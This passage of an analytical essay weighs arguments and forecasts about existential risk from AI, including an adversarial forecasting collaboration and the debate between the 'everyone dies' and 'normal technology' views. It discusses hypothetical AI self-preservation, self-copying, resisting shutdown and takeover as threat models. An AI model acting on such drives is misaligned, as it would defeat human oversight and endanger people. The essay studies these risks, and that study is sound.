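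Combining experts' judgements is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they count the rest as ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, since either could have found good evidence. If they count the rest as certainty of safety, the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the cases in which the experts contradict each other and gives 4.2%. Yager's rule treats those cases as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange results, and that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility because they have had less practice with them.

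A government may also need a single number. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1%. The first reader's range, from 0.09% to 10.09%, doesn't settle whether to take it. With her fallback of 5%, the risk is 0.59% and the precaution isn't worth its cost, but with any fallback above about 9% it would be.

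## When the two sides disagree about what good reasoning is

Standards of reasoning can settle a dispute only if both sides accept them. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about the standards too, for example about how far to trust a long theoretical argument about something that has never happened. Raters could score both sides' arguments consistently and still favour one side because of the standards they chose.

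### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers chose them for their good rationales and willingness to work with others. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above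 10%. To find this group, the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, and then searched more widely.

The participants debated online for eight weeks. Moderators also ran about 35 one-hour video calls, in which a sceptic and a concerned participant each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics spent longer partly because they had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

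At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics' own list included the arguments that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory should not count for much without real examples. The concerned group attributed much the same arguments to them. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's points about fast progress, the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists without using independent raters, and some participants still felt misunderstood, but each group must have known the other's main arguments.

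Understanding the arguments changed few minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to new attention to AI from governments and the public after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

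This outcome is fairly common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had at least run new studies together, but no study the forecasters could have run in eight weeks would have shown what AI would do by 2100.

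### Looking for an event that would change their minds

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four questions in more depth. For each event, participants gave its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it did not. The table shows each group's medians for five of the events.

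| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters become concerned about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
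| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The crux about testers was the best one for bringing the groups together. The median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant differed by 22.7 percentage points, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to this crux would narrow the gap by 1.2 points on average, or about 5%.

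One reason the figure is so low is that nobody can expect their own probability to rise or fall on average, since anyone who did should change it now. Two people can therefore expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is, because each then expects the other to be surprised. A sceptic with the pseudonym Flint put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1%, and a concerned participant called Riley put it at 30%. Flint gave the testers a 1% chance of finding these abilities, and Riley gave them 55%. Riley would go up to 35% if they did and down to about 24% if they didn't, while Flint would hardly move either way. Flint should therefore expect the gap of 28.9 points to shrink to about 23, and Riley should expect it to stay at almost 29.

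People with very low estimates must also think it unlikely that they will find evidence that would raise those estimates substantially. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to a discovery that would raise her estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Some much-discussed events would barely change either group's view of the risk. Neither group's median estimate would change if US growth exceeded 4%. Both groups also said their view would hardly change if AI solved novel mathematics problems, which it has since done.

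These conditional forecasts may not be reliable. One question was about two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it did not. When they spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17% if it happened, so the incidents now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because some people expected such incidents to lead to strict regulation.

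The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected that AI would displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

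### Theory or track record

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement was not about AI. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, and thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a good guide. The sceptics had seen many plausible theories fail in a complicated world, and expected technology and society to change slowly. They said they would take the theory more seriously if someone demonstrated the dangerous abilities it predicts.

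Both groups also argued that long chains of events are unlikely. The sceptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and the concerned group said that survival requires many things to go right. One participant called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Similarly, everyone agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. For the sceptics, the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. For the concerned group, it was that people would go on living safely beside machines smarter than themselves.

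Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. If AI safety researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' would not move. If superforecasters became concerned, the sceptics' median would rise to 1%. Of the other near-term events in the table, only the testers' discovery would change it at least as much. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence.

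Superforecasters and safety researchers might each give higher marks to the style of reasoning they use themselves, which is a problem for anyone recruiting a panel to rate arguments about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions for future research include whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. An answer would give one side's standard some support, at least on questions with known outcomes.

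### The case that superintelligence would kill everyone

The two best-known arguments of 2025 show the same division. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone built superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) with methods like today's, it would kill everyone on Earth.

They start from how modern AI is made. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can reliably read those goals from the numbers. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee that the system wants what its makers want. Natural selection, for comparison, favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception.

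Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly want things its makers never intended. Even without hating people, it would have reason to kill them, because it could use the energy and materials they depend on, and because they might try to switch it off or build a rival. They compare the conflict to a beginner's game against a very strong chess program, where the beginner can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. They also argue that engineers would have no chance to learn from failure, since safety methods tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one that could kill everyone. They therefore want governments to agree to stop anyone from building such systems.

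### The case for AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they think it will change the world as other general-purpose technologies have, with people still in charge.

A new method has no economic effect until companies turn it into products, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades in the most important uses. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, and they think monitoring and restricting AI systems will work even if the systems don't share human values. They classify a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as a speculative risk. They mainly recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm of any origin.

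The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that adoption will be slow once AI is very advanced, that control without alignment is enough, and that governments can give speculative risks a low priority.

### The same standards for both

The usual standards of good reasoning are that an author states assumptions, considers alternatives, uses comparison classes, expresses uncertainty, reasons logically and says what would change the conclusion.

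Both works state their main assumptions, but each relies on one of them more heavily than it can easily justify. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would pursue its goals so relentlessly that it would leave people nothing to live on. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration objected to this step, arguing that an AI could have a huge range of goals and that killing everyone would help with few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will have little effect until people adopt it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they concede that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An AI that acted without permission might not have to wait for adoption either.

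Yudkowsky and Soares discuss many proposals for making superintelligence safe and reject them all. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment in *AI as Normal Technology*, but they aim to describe the median outcome. Even someone who gave catastrophe a 40% chance could agree that the median outcome doesn't include one. The essay could therefore be right about the most likely course of events and still leave most of the dispute about risk unresolved.

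The essay's strength is its use of electricity and the internet as comparison classes, because a reader can check their histories, including how long factories and offices took to change. The book's comparisons with natural selection and chess explain how something could go wrong, but not how often it does. The comparison with natural selection is also imperfect, because AI developers can deliberately inspect their systems, retrain them and start again, whereas natural selection is not a deliberate process.

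The book expresses uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive and how it would kill people, but almost none about the result. That is hard to justify for an argument with several steps. If the conclusion depends on five steps, being 95% sure of it requires being about 99% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold. The authors can reply that many routes lead to the same end, as in chess, but that claim is itself one of the disputed steps. The essay is more modest and admits that its predictions are uncertain, but it gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether a 5% risk would surprise its authors.

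The essay is clearer than the book about what would count against it. It makes predictions meant to show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, including that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting world events. By 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters, so this prediction may soon be seriously tested. The book is harder to test because Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure only when an AI is strong enough to win. They would not be much reassured by years of good behaviour from weaker systems. But their argument would be much weaker if engineers learned to read an AI's goals directly and correct them.

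*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a critical post on an effective altruism forum, says the book consists entirely of narrative arguments, which make a conclusion seem likely because it fits a story. The book does contain a long fictional scenario and many parables. In one, a king threatens to execute alchemists who fail to make gold. The critic first took the gold to mean godlike AI, which would make the parable an argument that nobody can build it, but the authors meant AI that shares human values. This confusion is a good reason not to count parables as evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim that training can produce unintended goals, which researchers can study in existing systems.

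### Standards that favour one side

Requiring comparison classes favours Narayanan and Kapoor because it rules out, without examination, any claim that no past case resembles superintelligence. Dropping the requirement would be unfair to them, since anyone can escape a poor historical record by calling their prediction unprecedented. A fairer test is to ask both sides which features of a past case matter and why. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why the history of electricity applies to machines that make plans, and Yudkowsky and Soares why the speed at which people adopted other technologies does not apply to AI.

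People can also demand testability from only one side. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into their premises, analyses the case made by the investor Marc Andreessen. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The first objection is fair against someone who predicts doom without giving a date or any signs to look for. But the belief that people will always keep control of AI is no easier to test in advance, and the second objection assumes that the prediction of disaster is the extraordinary claim.

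The forum critic prefers the standard of evidence-based policy, which relies on rigorous, replicated studies. This standard works well for choosing between two medicines, but the case for acting early on a technology that doesn't exist yet will always fail it. One commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision and may rest on no better evidence. The critic answered that money not spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits, which is a good argument about charity but less helpful to a government deciding whether to regulate AI.

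Other standards count against the sceptical side. *AI as Normal Technology* would lose marks under a rule that every forecast must include a probability, because Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are misleading. It would also lose marks under a rule requiring a detailed description of the world of 2045, because they regard detailed long-range scenarios as useful only within the worldview they reject. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they wanted to offer an alternative to treating AI as exceptional.

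### Should governments use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose probability estimate leads to a ban must therefore be able to justify the estimate to the people the ban restricts. This argument could be right even if AI turns out not to be a normal technology.

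They see only three ways to justify a probability. The first is the frequency of similar past events, but they think nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. The second is a reliable model, such as the one Sherlock Holmes uses to work out his exact chance of catching a thief who is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. No such model exists for AI. The third is the judgement of a forecaster whose record people trust, but no record covers anything similar enough. In the rationales from the 2022 tournament, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They don't object to forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record there.

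One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They would probably answer that people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle about who must justify a policy, but it doesn't make the risk any lower.

An argument without numbers still relies on estimates. The essay recommends policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but people disagree about what words like "negligible" mean. Heuer's 1999 book on intelligence analysis reports that 23 NATO officers gave widely different probabilities for the same phrases. Rough numbers may also be good enough for some decisions. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. If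 so, a government could act without deciding which group was right, though it would still have to decide that the risk was not far below 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasters towards high estimates, because the logarithmic score penalizes anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, with each tenfold step equally likely. Her median is about 0.3%, but her average is about 1.4%, and reporting the average gives her the best expected score. That estimate isn't inflated, because the average is the right probability to use when she doesn't know which value is correct.

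The argument is more convincing when it concerns particular policies. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight Institute, Thompson accepts their view of its economic effects so far but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. They answer that such action needs a stronger justification when it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of criminals, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They also say that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting releases would gain little time. They would rather pay for better cyber-defences in hospitals and schools and stricter screening of orders for biological materials.

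Those measures make sense whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%, so nobody needs an exact probability to support them. But they wouldn't stop the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. To choose resilience instead of a halt, a government has to judge that their estimate of the risk is much too high, which requires some view of the probability.

### Motive and selection

Each side has an explanation for the other's errors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. In the AI safety community, they say, giving a high estimate of the risk has become a way to show commitment. They also think the forecasting community leans towards worry because it overlaps with effective altruism. This last explanation fits the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament poorly, since few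 of them had been to an effective altruism meetup and most of their estimates were low.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those reasons out because of where they place the burden of proof. For example, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting this too. Money could also influence either side, since investors in AI companies would lose from strict regulation and safety organisations raise funds from people who fear disaster.

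Selection also shaped the adversarial collaboration, because the organisers chose people for the views they already held. A lasting disagreement was therefore likely from the start. The institute noticed that the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, and early reviewers of its report suggested that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. The collaboration had 22 participants and no personality tests, so these are only impressions. Conscientious people may be more careful with evidence, and open-minded people may be quicker to see that the world has changed, so even a confirmed difference in personality would not show which group to believe.
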